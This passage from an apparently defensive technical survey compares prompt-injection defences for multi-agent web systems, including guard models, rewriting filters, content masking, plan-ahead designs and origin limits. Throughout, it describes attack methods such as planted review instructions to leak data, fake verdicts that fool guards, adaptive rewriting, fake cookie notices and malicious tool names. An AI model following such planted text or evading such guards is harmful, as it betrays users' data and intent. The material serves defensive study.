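Perplexity's evaluation also found general weaknesses in detectors. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reports that three harmless texts resembling prompts were enough to lower accuracy. Attacks in visible places such as footers were harder to detect than attacks in HTML comments, which is a problem for a system that reads reviews. Attacks in several languages reduced the detection rate to 76%. The Decoder attributes this drop to many models' focus on English trigger words.

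### The cost of false alarms

A guard that flags harmless pages interrupts the work or leads the user to approve everything. Cao and colleagues measured false alarms on 802 harmless WebArena tasks, in which an agent based on GPT-4o took 7,605 steps. The larger WebAgentGuard raised a false alarm at 13.1% of the steps, or more than one per task, and the smaller WARD at 0.26%, or about one per 40 tasks. The agent's task performance fell by 7.9% with WebAgentGuard and by 0.4% with WARD.

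The two overlapping teams also published different timings for WebAgentGuard. In the first paper, the larger version took 3.24 seconds per judgement, less than any of the agents it accompanied, so it caused no delay. In the second, it took about ten seconds, longer than most of the agents, while WARD took less than two and a half. A builder should time a guard on the pages and hardware the system will use.

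Even a correct alarm can do harm, because both guards flag or pass the whole observation. If a rival of the second hotel plants an obvious injection in one of the hotel's reviews and the system skips the page, the hotel drops out of the comparison, which may be what the rival wanted. The output should at least include a notice that the system excluded a page, with the reason.

### Rewriting the page for one task

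A rewriting filter removes the suspicious passage and keeps the rest, so the other reviews of the second hotel would remain available. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to do this. It takes a trusted instruction and untrusted data, and returns a cleaned copy of the data for the agent's main model.

Filtering is difficult because not every command is an attack. An email with a to-do list is full of commands, and an agent asked to summarize the list needs them. DataFilter therefore uses the agent's instruction to decide what to keep. Training maximizes the probability that the filter, given the instruction *u* and the received data *x*, produces *x*′, the same data without the injection.

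Wang and colleagues made the training examples from about 19,000 ordinary pairs of instructions and texts. They inserted a second instruction at the beginning, the end or a random point of each text, and kept untouched copies so that the filter would also learn to leave harmless text alone. An early version of the filter deleted the injection and then invented a continuation. To prevent this, the researchers included texts that break off abruptly, with the unfinished original as the correct answer.

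In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email, DataFilter reduced the success rates of the two strongest attacks from 42.2% and 42.5% to 0.2% and 0.0%. On InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the results of simulated tools, the basic attack's success rate fell from 34.4% to 2.0%. The filter lowered the agent's usefulness by about one percentage point on average across several benchmarks. These tests used tool results and general texts, so they don't show how well the filter works on a long web page.

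In these tests, the trusted instruction was the user's task. In the hotel system, the builder has to choose between the user's request and the browsing subagent's brief, and the filter may produce different pages for each:

- The user's request includes sending a message to a colleague. A planted sentence about sending the findings to another address could look relevant to that task.
- The brief says only to summarize the reviews. Sending anything is clearly outside it, so the filter has a better reason to delete the sentence. But it may also delete something the user needs, such as a hotel's notice to call ahead for late arrival, if the orchestrator left that need out of the brief.

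A more serious problem is that DataFilter's design assumes an attacker cannot change the trusted instruction, which here is the brief. Planted text in a report about one hotel may influence the orchestrator when it writes the next brief. If that brief asks the subagent to collect the outside address, the filter will treat the address as relevant and keep it.

One remedy is to write the briefs for all three hotels before any agent opens a page. Another is to give the filter the user's original request and a fixed description of the subagent's role. This is practical, since Lin and colleagues' supervisor already receives both the overall task and the agent's local task. However, Wang and colleagues trained DataFilter on a single instruction and did not test it with two. WARD, WebAgentGuard and the relevance filters also take a task as input, so the same choice affects them.

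### Attackers who know the filter

The main objection to learned filters is that attackers can adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) states in its subtitle that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against prompt injection. A developer trains a filter, tests it on a list of known attacks and puts it into use. An attacker can then try different wordings until one gets through. Testing on a fixed list only measures resistance to attacks written without knowledge of the filter.

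When WebAgentGuard's developers added text to malicious pages telling the guard to answer "negative", its recall on VPI-Bench rose to 100%, probably because the command was an obvious sign of an attack. In later tests, Cao and colleagues planted a fake verdict in the guard's own output format. With the fake verdict in the HTML, the larger WebAgentGuard model's recall on WARD-Test fell from 85.2% to 22.9%. WARD, which was trained on attacks against itself, still caught every attack.

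PromptArmor, another rewriting filter, asks a general language model to find the injected text and then deletes it. In Wang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, no fixed attack succeeded against it more than 2.5% of the time. Cao and colleagues tested it on question answering, summarizing and code generation, using an attacker based on GPT-5.1 that kept the most promising attacks and rewrote them over several rounds. These attacks succeeded on 92.2% of samples against PromptArmor, compared with 3.2% against the smaller WARD. The tasks differ between the two studies, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but the low rate in the fixed tests did not predict the high rate against the adaptive attacker.

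The comparison did not include DataFilter. Wang and colleagues left out attacks that use automated optimization to find effective wording, arguing that these are hard to mount against closed models. They acknowledged that the most advanced of these attacks can break all existing defences. DataFilter's near-zero rates therefore apply only to fixed attacks.

WARD gives the best answer so far to the objection. Before the third stage of training, an adaptive attacker with ten attempts got past the smaller version of the guard on 28.8% of samples. After that stage, the attacker succeeded on 5.6% of samples against the smaller version and 3.1% against the larger one. The attacker could also read the guard's reasoning, which someone planting an injection in a hotel review normally couldn't do.

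The results still call for caution, partly because the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the attacks in training and in this test. The attacks' success rate was close to zero after five attempts but had risen by the tenth, so the figures don't show where it would level off. Cao and colleagues have also released WARD publicly, so attackers can practise on a private copy as often as they like. The researchers concede that WARD may miss attacks that make tiny changes to a page's pixels and contain no readable instruction.

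Newer test sets now include adaptive attacks. One component of *BrowseSafe++* (2026) has attacks that develop through feedback, and the set supplies several views of each attacked page and a harmless counterpart. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses adaptive attacks that hide where they lead.

### Choosing a filter and placing it

The evidence for these filters comes from very different tests:

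| Filter | What it returns | Agents in the tests | Attacks in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-Driven Observation | List of relevant elements | No experiments | None |
| FocusAgent | Relevant lines of the page | One | Lower success reported |
| Lin and colleagues' supervisor | Shortened observation | Several | None |
| WebAgentGuard | Verdict on the page | One | Fixed |
| WARD | Verdict, goal and location | One | Fixed and adaptive |
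| BrowseSafe | Verdict on the page | None, pages only | Fixed |
| DataFilter | Page without the injection | One | Fixed |

The supervisor is the only filter here that researchers have tried in multi-agent systems, and they never tested it against attacks. Among detectors for the hotel system, WARD has the strongest evidence, because it raises few false alarms and has been tested against adaptive attackers. DataFilter has one advantage for this task, which is that it can remove a malicious review and keep the hotel in the comparison. A builder could run WARD first and send only the flagged pages to DataFilter, though nobody has published a test of this combination.

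Neither filter would justify giving the system unrestricted power to send messages. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not eliminate any class of attack, and that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. The reviewer can also attack without issuing a command, for example by falsely stating that the second hotel has won every local award. A detector would find no instruction in that statement, but it may still change the ranking.

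If a system combines a guard with a filter that shortens pages, the guard should read the full page before the shortening model does, because that model is also exposed to the planted text. Page length then becomes a concern. Chen and colleagues limited each example to 8,192 tokens in the first stage of WebAgentGuard's training, and a hotel page with hundreds of reviews could exceed that even after its code is removed. A useful test is to put the planted review near the end of the longest page the system is likely to open.

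## Hiding untrusted page content from the planning agent

A filter can hide all the guest reviews from the model that chooses the actions, without having to detect which ones contain attacks. But the hotel task depends on the reviews, so another part of the system has to read them and pass on the information the task requires.

### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a post on his software blog, divided an assistant into three parts:

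- The privileged model receives the user's requests and can use tools, for example to send an email.
- The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted content. It has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment.
- The controller is ordinary software. It runs the tools, stores the untrusted text and decides what each model receives.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email, stores it as VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1, the controller puts the full email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to display VAR2. The user reads the summary, but neither the summary nor the email enters the privileged model's prompt.

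Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and one programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. A malicious summary could also persuade the user to paste private data into an attacker's site. He later welcomed CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, for addressing a flaw in his solution. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and checks where each step sends its data.

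The pattern fits email better than web pages. The controller can store an email unread because it arrives as a separate item, but a hotel page mixes the reviews with the buttons and menus the agent needs to see.

### Untrusted Content Masking

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, by Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, adapts the pattern to web pages. The method relies on sites usually displaying all their reviews through the same kind of DOM element. A program can therefore find and hide the reviews without interpreting their text.

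The researchers treat content as untrusted if the site's owner cannot vouch for it. This covers reviews and comments, and also listings that the owner imports from elsewhere. The masking works in four steps:

1. The site owner labels the elements that hold untrusted content and gives each kind a readable name, such as "review-text".
2. When the page loads, a script hides the labelled elements and shows a numbered placeholder for each, such as "review-text:4". It does the same for content that appears later.
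3. The agent uses the rest of the page normally. It can click a placeholder that serves as a link, but the click doesn't reveal the hidden text.
4. When the agent needs something from a hidden element, it sends a quarantined model the element's ID, a question and the type of answer it wants.

The main design allows these types of answer:

| Type of answer | What the agent must specify | Example for a hotel review |
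|---|---|---|
| True or false | Nothing more | Does the guest mention noise? |
| Whole or decimal number | Lowest and highest value | How many nights did the guest stay, from 1 to 30? |
| Date | Nothing more | When did the stay begin? |
| Choice from a list | Up to ten options | Is the review positive, mixed or negative? |

Ordinary code checks that the answer fits the type before the agent receives it. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element during a task. Its instructions also forbid it from using lists of options to reconstruct hidden text letter by letter.

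### One question about the planted review

In the hotel system, the browsing subagent would see the masked page. Suppose the second hotel has 40 reviews and the placeholder "review-text:4" replaces the text of the planted one. The subagent requests a whole number from 1 to 5 for how satisfied that review's author was.

The quarantined model receives the whole review, including the planted instruction. It writes a few sentences of reasoning, which the subagent never receives, and then a final answer. An honest answer might be 4. If the planted instruction takes full control of the model, the answer might be 5, but it cannot be the outside address because the answer must be a number from 1 to 5.

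The order to send a copy therefore does not reach the planning agent. The order to rank the hotel first can still have a small effect. With *n* reviews scored from 1 to 5, one false answer moves the average by at most 4/*n*, or 0.1 points for 40 reviews. The reviewer could raise the average just as much by writing an enthusiastic review with no instruction in it.

This limit holds only because the quarantined model reads each review in a separate call, with no memory of the others. If it read all 40 together and returned a single score, one planted review could determine the result. Nikolić and colleagues point out that with separate calls, an attacker has to control a large share of the reviews to distort the total reliably.

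The restriction also hides information that the user wants. The message to the colleague is supposed to give reasons for the choice. The subagent can ask whether each guest mentions noise, cleanliness or breakfast and count the answers, but a complaint about bedbugs will stay hidden unless it asks about bedbugs. On Booking.com, property owners supply the titles, descriptions and photos, so the researchers class them as untrusted. This hides even the hotels' names, and the subagent would have to ask whether each hidden title matches a name in the user's request.

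When a task needs free text, the agent can declare the task unsolvable and then request a text answer. The user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, which they can approve, edit or reject. In the hotel system, this request must go to the human user, and so must a guard model's alarms. Willison warned in 2023 that people who face many such requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

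### Tests of the masked agent

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a web shop, a forum and a travel booking site. Each site had ten tasks, half of which required information from masked content. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the quarantined model was always Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Over three runs, the masked agents did about as well as undefended ones on both halves of the tasks. The median cost per task rose to between 1.05 and 1.84 times that of the undefended agent, and it rose more on tasks that required questions about hidden content. About 15% of the tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page. These pages contained no attacks, so the experiment measured only the masked agents' usefulness and cost.

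The researchers then ran 41 task templates from WebArena on GitLab, a real platform for software projects, with labels they had written by hand. The masked agents solved most of the templates. Models marked four as unsolvable because each required free text from a hidden element, such as a contributor's name or a file's contents. Once the agents could request text answers with the user's approval, they solved as many tasks as the undefended agents.

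The researchers tested security with attacks from WASP, which they strengthened because the originals no longer worked against recent models. They replaced conspicuous issue titles with ordinary ones and wrote most of the planted instructions to look like notes from the user. For three of the 12 attack goals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the attack in up to five rounds, using the reasoning of the target agent, Claude Sonnet 4, as feedback.

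| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% ± 8 | 97% ± 5 |
| Warning in the agent's prompt | 8% ± 8 | 100% |
| Masking | 0% | 100% |

The zero attack success rate is fairly weak evidence by itself, because only about one attack in six succeeded without any defence. The task also suited masking, because the agent had to answer a yes-or-no question: whether an issue mentioned critical data loss. The design of masking is a better argument for it, since a true-or-false answer can't contain an instruction, however persuasive the original text was. That argument holds only if the page is labelled correctly and the site's owner is honest.

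### Honest sites and correct labels

Masking does not protect an agent from a site whose owner plants the instruction, because the owner decides which elements to label. Site operators planted most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, so this exception is large. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking on a list of trusted domains and detectors elsewhere. They cite an estimate that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic. Such a list might include a large booking site but probably not a small hotel's own site.

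Hiding untrusted content also requires labels that mark it. On GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com, the researchers needed only 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site to cover all the untrusted regions. These selectors are patterns that match page elements by features such as their tag or class name. Sites don't have to provide the labels, so the researchers tested whether a language model could write the selectors instead.

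A model that read the full page to find its untrusted parts would be exposed to the attack. The researchers therefore replaced all the text with notes of its length and removed identifying details from links and images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received this stripped page with a short description of the site, proposed selectors, and then looked for any it had missed. The researchers compared the results with their own labels, grouping elements of the same type:

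| Site | Correctly masked | Masked unnecessarily | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.88 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.84 |

F1 is a combined score that penalizes unnecessary masking and missed content equally, but unnecessary masking makes the agent ask some extra questions, while a missed element exposes it directly to untrusted text. Of the element types that people had labelled untrusted, the model missed about 7% on Booking and about 10% on GitLab, whereas the strict guarantee requires it to miss none.

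In one experiment, the researchers deliberately left one kind of element exposed, the issue description that contained the attacks. The attacks' success rate rose from zero to 6% ± 5, about the same as with a warning in the prompt. They suggest it didn't rise further because the masked agent's instructions still warned it about malicious content. A builder who relies on automatic labels should therefore have a person check every kind of review or comment element. A site redesign can also make old selectors stop matching.

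### Wrong answers of the right type

Even with masking, the quarantined model can return a false answer of the correct type. To explore the consequences, Nikolić and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could choose every answer within the permitted types. Most of the attacks it found on GitLab only disrupted the work, for example by reporting that a completed action had failed, but two could have caused real harm.

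In one of these, the user asks the agent to invite Marko to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it goes down the list and has the quarantined model check whether each one is "dotfiles". The attacker has planted a project near the top of the list, and the quarantined model falsely returns "true" for it. The agent then stops looking and invites Marko to the wrong project.

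The other attack makes the agent add the wrong person to a project. The user asks for "stefan01", and the agent searches for "stefan". The attacker has registered a longer username with the same beginning, worded so that the quarantined model identifies it as the right person. This attack is harder because the attacker must predict both the task and the search term and fit the manipulation into a username.

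Either attack could succeed because the agent acts on the first match. The researchers propose checking all the candidates and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. In the hotel system, the browsing subagent could ask about every title in the search results before it opens a hotel's page. This wouldn't help if the quarantined model also rejected the genuine hotel, but to cause that, the attacker would have to influence the model's answer about a title that somebody else wrote.

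### Planning the whole task in advance

A masked agent still sees the trusted part of the page and chooses its next action after every answer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a planner that writes a complete plan before seeing anything on the screen. A separate program then carries out the plan. The system is for computer-use agents, which operate desktop programs as well as browsers.

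The planner cannot see the screen, so it writes conditions in advance, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, with a branch for each answer. At each stage, a quarantined vision model describes the current screen, and another quarantined call checks the description against a condition and returns true or false. The program then follows the matching branch. The vision model can also supply a button's position, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

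This design provides control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as confining a system to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted content may still influence which existing branch the program follows. Masking is less strict because the agent decides what to do next after it receives an answer. A false report that a message failed to send could lead the agent to send it again, even if no plan included a second attempt.

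The planner, however, has to foresee everything that might appear on the screen. On AgentDojo, where tools have clear names and predictable outputs, plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, they averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches. About half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure is the share of 109 tasks in which at least one of five plans succeeded. With a single plan, the share was 28.4%. The system can reach the higher figure only if it can tell which plan will work. In live use, a failed plan might book a room or send a message before the system tries another.

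An attacker can also misdirect an agent that follows a fixed plan. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a routine step for closing such notices, so the vision model finds the fake one, and clicking it opens the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the DOM detected the fake notice in simple banner ads but not in HTML5 ads. A second model that checked the first could not reliably separate fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate clicks. Another attack changed the pixels of an advertisement and got past both checks.

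### Typed site interfaces

The fake cookie notice works because what a click does depends on what is under the pointer. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing clicks with a typed interface for each site, which is a list of functions with documented inputs, outputs and effects. A hotel site might have one function that returns a hotel's reviews and another that books a room.

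The interface alone wouldn't stop the attack, because an agent that reads the planted instruction before choosing its next call could still follow it. The agent therefore has to write its whole program before it reads any reviews. For the hotel task, the program could fetch the reviews of all three hotels, have a quarantined model score each one, calculate the averages and message the colleague. The program would contain no step for sending anything to another address, and text in a review couldn't add one.

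Piet and colleagues examined how many tasks would allow this. Six annotators classified the 860 tasks they counted in WebArena and concluded that a program could complete 81% of them without any language model at run time. The other 19% needed a quarantined model to interpret text. No task required a new plan based on what the agent found. However, the annotators ran no agent and assumed every site had a complete interface. On WebArena's discussion forum, the site's existing functions are enough for only 33% of the tasks. Some requests outside the benchmark don't fit the design at all, such as asking an agent to read new emails and follow the instructions in them.

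An overlapping team then built a working version called Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote the interfaces by hand and used browser automation where a site had no suitable function. A coding agent with no access to the live site writes a Python program and tests it on made-up data, and a separate process runs it. If the program fails, the coding agent receives a restricted error message that must not contain site content, and it can revise the program up to three times.

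Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks across three models. An agent that had the same interfaces but chose its actions one at a time completed 66.7%, and a browser-only agent completed 55.1%. Baya did worse than the step-by-step agent on some shopping tasks. A person can repeat an order by pressing "Reorder", but a program may have to find the old order, create a cart, add the item and enter the delivery details again. Baya also took 327 seconds per task on average, compared with 60 for the browser-only agent.

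No WASP attack influenced Baya's actions in the tests. Chow and colleagues report that attacks influenced what the two step-by-step agents did along the way at rates of 16.2% and 25.5%. Even without the defence, however, attacks were completed in only one combination of agent, model and site, at a rate of 5.6%.

The same team also compared Baya directly with Untrusted Content Masking, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on GitLab:

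| Measure | Untrusted Content Masking | Baya |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, out of 154 GitLab tasks | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Success of 48 WASP attacks | 0% | 0% |
| Average time per task | 469 seconds | 327 seconds |
| Average model cost per task | $4.01 | $0.70 |

The completion rates are the most useful part of this comparison, although Baya's developers ran it. The times and costs may be less comparable, because masking ran only on GitLab and Baya also ran on other sites. The times and costs also leave out the work of preparing the interfaces. GitLab alone has 1,028 callable functions with incomplete documentation, and someone has to keep the interface up to date, while masking needs a few dozen selectors. A typed interface may be worth the work if all three hotels are on one booking site that the system uses every day, but masking is more practical if each hotel has its own site.

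Having a language model write the interface would save labour but give attackers another way in. Piet and colleagues warn that a model exploring a live site could read a planted review and put an unwanted action into one of the functions. Every later program that used the function would carry out that action. They recommend writing the functions by hand or checking them before use. Even a correct interface doesn't protect the ranking, since the quarantined model may still score a review wrongly.

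### Restricting the agent by origin

Browsers keep websites apart through the same-origin policy. An origin is the protocol, domain name and port a page comes from. A script from one origin cannot normally read or change a page from another, even if one page is embedded in the other as a frame. A web agent can bypass this separation if it reads both pages and types what it found on one into the other.

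*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's plan to restrict the agent in its browser to origins relevant to the user's task. The agent may only read some of these origins, but may read and act on others. If a page contains a frame from an unrelated origin, such as an advertisement, the browser hides the frame from the model. A separate gating function, which never reads untrusted page content, must approve each new origin. Another check lets the model open only known public web addresses, because an address the model composes could contain private data. Google's first version tracked only the origins the agent could act on.

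These limits do much less against the hotel review. They apply to whole origins, and the review has the same origin as the rest of the hotel page, so the planner would still read it. The limits could keep the agent from opening the attacker's site or typing into it, and could hide a malicious advertisement served from another origin. Chrome also has a second model that can veto each action, and it sees only a description of the action, not the page's text.

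In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner at the University of Washington tested how seven browsers with built-in or added agents handled this separation (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*). In their main attack, the user opens a malicious page that contains a frame from a sensitive site, such as a bank, and asks the agent for a summary. A planted instruction tells the agent to include the frame's content and enter the summary into a form, which sends it to the attacker.

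The full attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions, so the attack could work on them if the agent obeyed the planted instruction. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents fewer abilities and had stronger protection. The attack also requires the sensitive site to allow other pages to embed it, which many sites forbid. But it can also run in the other direction, with a malicious advertisement stealing content from the page around it, such as the user's booking details on a hotel site.

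These tests took place within three months of Google's announcement, so they may not reflect later versions of Chrome. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from DataFilter's developers, found in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that agents often carried data between origins even when nobody was attacking them. They added SOPGuard to the open-source browser BrowserOS to enforce the same-origin policy, and report little loss of usefulness or speed. A builder could combine such a rule with masking, which would hide the reviews that share an origin with the hotel page.

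## Whether a filter on the page covers every agent behind it

In the hotel system, only the browsing subagent opens web pages. If a filter deletes the planted instruction before that subagent reads the review, the instruction can't appear in the subagent's report, the orchestrator's plan or the brief for the messaging subagent. One filter would then protect all three agents, and the builder would have only one component to test and update.

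Text that never enters a system can't spread through it, so the argument is sound if three conditions hold:

1. Everything that any agent reads from outside passes through the filter.
2. The filter misses nothing that could change what the system does.
3. The filter judges text by the user's request, and not only by the brief of the agent that is reading.

Even a single agent needs a filter that covers everything it reads and misses few injections, but both are harder to achieve when several agents split the work. Each agent may read pages differently, and together they may read far more of them. The agent that reads a page may also know little about what the user wants.

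### Routes around the filter

A filter usually sits on one channel, such as the text that a browsing tool extracts from a page. The same words can reach an agent through other channels. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists emails, PDFs, database records, images, messages from other agents and the protocols that connect agents to tools. A slightly larger version of the hotel system could have all of these gaps:

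| Route | How it could arise | What reaches an agent unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The browsing subagent attaches a picture of the page to its report | The review, as an image |
| Search results | The orchestrator searches for the hotels by name | A snippet that quotes the review |
| File | A hotel offers its price list as a PDF | The document's text and its file name |
| Email | The messaging subagent reads a reply | The whole email |
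| Second fetch | A checking agent opens the page with its own tool | The whole page |
| Tools supplied by the page | The hotel's site offers agents a booking function | The function's name, description and results |

According to *SnapGuard* (2026), some agents work only from screenshots and never receive a page's HTML. A filter that deletes a sentence from the extracted text does not protect such an agent, because the sentence still appears in the screenshot. Masking avoids this problem by changing the page before the screenshot is taken. In a system like Magentic-One, whose browsing agent returns both a screenshot and a written description, a text filter would protect only the description.

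A filter installed only in the first worker's harness would not have protected the verifier that reopened a poisoned page and repeated the deletion. It is safer to put the filter in a shared service through which every agent has to fetch its pages.

Attacks hidden in files need to be tested separately. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *INFUSE* that web-agent benchmarks such as WASP put attacks only in the DOM and the rendered page. They tested command-line agents by hiding instructions in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Across 19 models, 19.6% of the attacks succeeded. On a subset of tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, the success rate was 58.2% without a defence and about 44% with either Llama Guard or Qwen Guard, which are general safety classifiers. Explicit warnings in the agent's prompt reduced it to 14.3%.

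Those two classifiers screen conversations for harmful content, so a detector trained on web pages, such as WARD, might perform differently on files. Still, the result shows that a builder can't assume a classifier made for one kind of text will work on another.

A filter on outside content also does nothing about an attack that is already inside. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They placed a sanitizer at every agent's input and output to check the format, look for instructions and limit the length. The success rate of attacks through tool outputs fell from 43% to 9.5%, but the rate for attacks in messages between agents stayed at 31%. This is odd, since the sanitizer also checked those messages, and Paul and Nandy don't explain it. Their paper is short and uses older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude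 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures are at most a hint that tool outputs and messages between agents need different defences.

### Tools that the page supplies

A newer route is WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a page offer functions for agents to call. A hotel's site could offer one function that returns reviews and another that books a room, so the agent wouldn't have to find and click buttons. Each function, or tool, has a name and a description that the agent reads before deciding whether to use it. Google is trying out WebMCP in Chrome, and Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that the proposal may still change.

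Attackers can hide instructions in a tool's description. Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, gives the example of a weather tool whose name includes an order to reveal the user's location. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises agent builders that an honest site's tool can also return text from third parties, such as user comments. If the hotel's tool returned the planted review, a filter that scans the page's HTML would never receive it.

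An agent may read these descriptions even if it has no permission to call the tools. In agent-browser, a program that lets models control a browser, the page's list of tools appears in ordinary browser results by default. Its documentation also warns that restricting an agent to certain domains doesn't prevent a page from describing a tool falsely.

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks through both tool descriptions and tool results. The attacker controls a third-party script that the site has loaded, such as one that shows advertisements. The browser treats this script as part of the site, so the script can register tools alongside the site's own. An attack counted as a success when the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the data.

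The researchers compared four levels of defence, with 80 attempts for each type of attack:

| Defence | Successes through descriptions | Successes through results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Labels showing each tool's origin | 71 | 38 |
| Removing the text by fixed rules | 25 | 2 |
| A quarantined model reads the text first | 0 | 2 |

The labels failed because the advertiser's script had the same origin as the hotel's own code, so it received an equally valid label. The rule-based defence removed the tools' descriptions but left their names. No attack succeeded against this defence when the tool's name was unrelated to the task, but 70% of attacks succeeded when the name sounded like an essential step.

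The quarantined model is a filter that inspects each description and result and passes on those that look safe. This makes it a weaker barrier than a quarantined model that can return only a number or a choice from a list. In the two attacks it failed to stop, the agent called a malicious tool because of its name, before the inspection was complete.

Lee and colleagues then gave an attacker the quarantined model's prompt and feedback on each attempt. The attacker moved the lure into the tool's name and got 15 of 16 attacks past the check on descriptions, typically after one rewrite. The researchers propose holding back every call until the system has checked all the text the agent can read about the tools.

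Chrome for Developers likewise advises agent builders to scan the page and all tool descriptions before any tool runs, and then to scan each result. If a result contains an injection, the agent should receive an error message instead. Chrome for Developers (2026) separately recommends that sites offering tools mark results containing users' text as untrusted and keep tool names within 30 characters. An attacker won't mark their own results as untrusted, but a harness could reject long names itself. That would stop Huang's weather tool, but not a malicious tool with a short name that sounds useful.

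In another experiment, a tool on one page returned an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to a second page. Deleting the tool at that point lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the instruction was still in the agent's conversation history. When the system also stopped treating the deleted tool's earlier results as trusted, the rate fell to zero. In the hotel system, the harness would have to do this for every agent that had received the text. A filter that detects the planted review on a second visit can't remove it from a report the orchestrator has already read.

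### How misses add up

Even on the channel that it covers, a filter will miss some attacks. *BrowseSafe++* allows an estimate for a good detector, because its test set pairs each of 9,175 attacked pages with a clean copy of the same page. Most of the planted instructions came from real websites. The researchers trained one small detector for text and another for screenshots, and the following miss rates can be calculated from their published scores:

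| Form of the page | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Markdown, a simplified text format | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Accessibility tree | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Screenshot | 7.2% | 6.1% |

The training and test pages came from the same method, so miss rates on other pages may be higher. The rates also differ by a factor of about four between HTML and the accessibility tree. A builder who quotes a detector's HTML score for agents that read accessibility trees could seriously underestimate how many injections the detector misses.

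A small miss rate can become a large risk when a system reads many pages. As an illustration, suppose that every page contains planted text, that the filter misses it with probability *m*, and that each miss is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* pages delivers unfiltered text is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This gives the following results for one agent that reads ten pages and for five subagents that read ten pages each:

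| Miss rate | One agent, 10 pages | Five subagents, 50 pages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 8% | 57% | 98% |

The increase comes from the number of pages, not the number of agents. A single agent that read all 50 pages would face the same 64%, but developers often use several subagents to read more pages at once.

Assuming that every page contains planted text is also a worst case. If only one page in a hundred did, a filter with a 2% miss rate would have about a 1% chance of letting any planted text through across 50 pages. An agent that reads a planted instruction also doesn't necessarily follow it.

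Misses are unlikely to be independent, however. An attacker might post the same review under all the hotels, and a detector that misses it once will probably miss it again. If the filter's verdict is the same every time, the chance that at least one copy gets through falls from 64% to 2%, but if one does, all 50 do. The expected number of misses is one either way. After such a failure, five subagents would return reports influenced by the same sentence, and the orchestrator could mistake their agreement for confirmation. *AgentCanary* (2026) makes a similar point about persistence: an attacker who poisons a shared page or document once may affect several agents without doing anything more.

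The 2% figure also applies only to fixed attacks. Once an adaptive attacker has found a wording that the filter misses, the chance of exposure is close to 100%. In the adaptive tests of *BrowseSafe++*, which attacked the agents rather than the detectors, rewriting the injections raised their success rate from a few percent to an average of 78.79%.

For the same reason, running the filter twice may achieve little. If two independent checks each miss 2% of attacks, together they would miss 0.04%, but two checks that miss the same attacks would still miss 2%. A second check is more useful if it differs from the first, for instance by running a different model on the screenshot.

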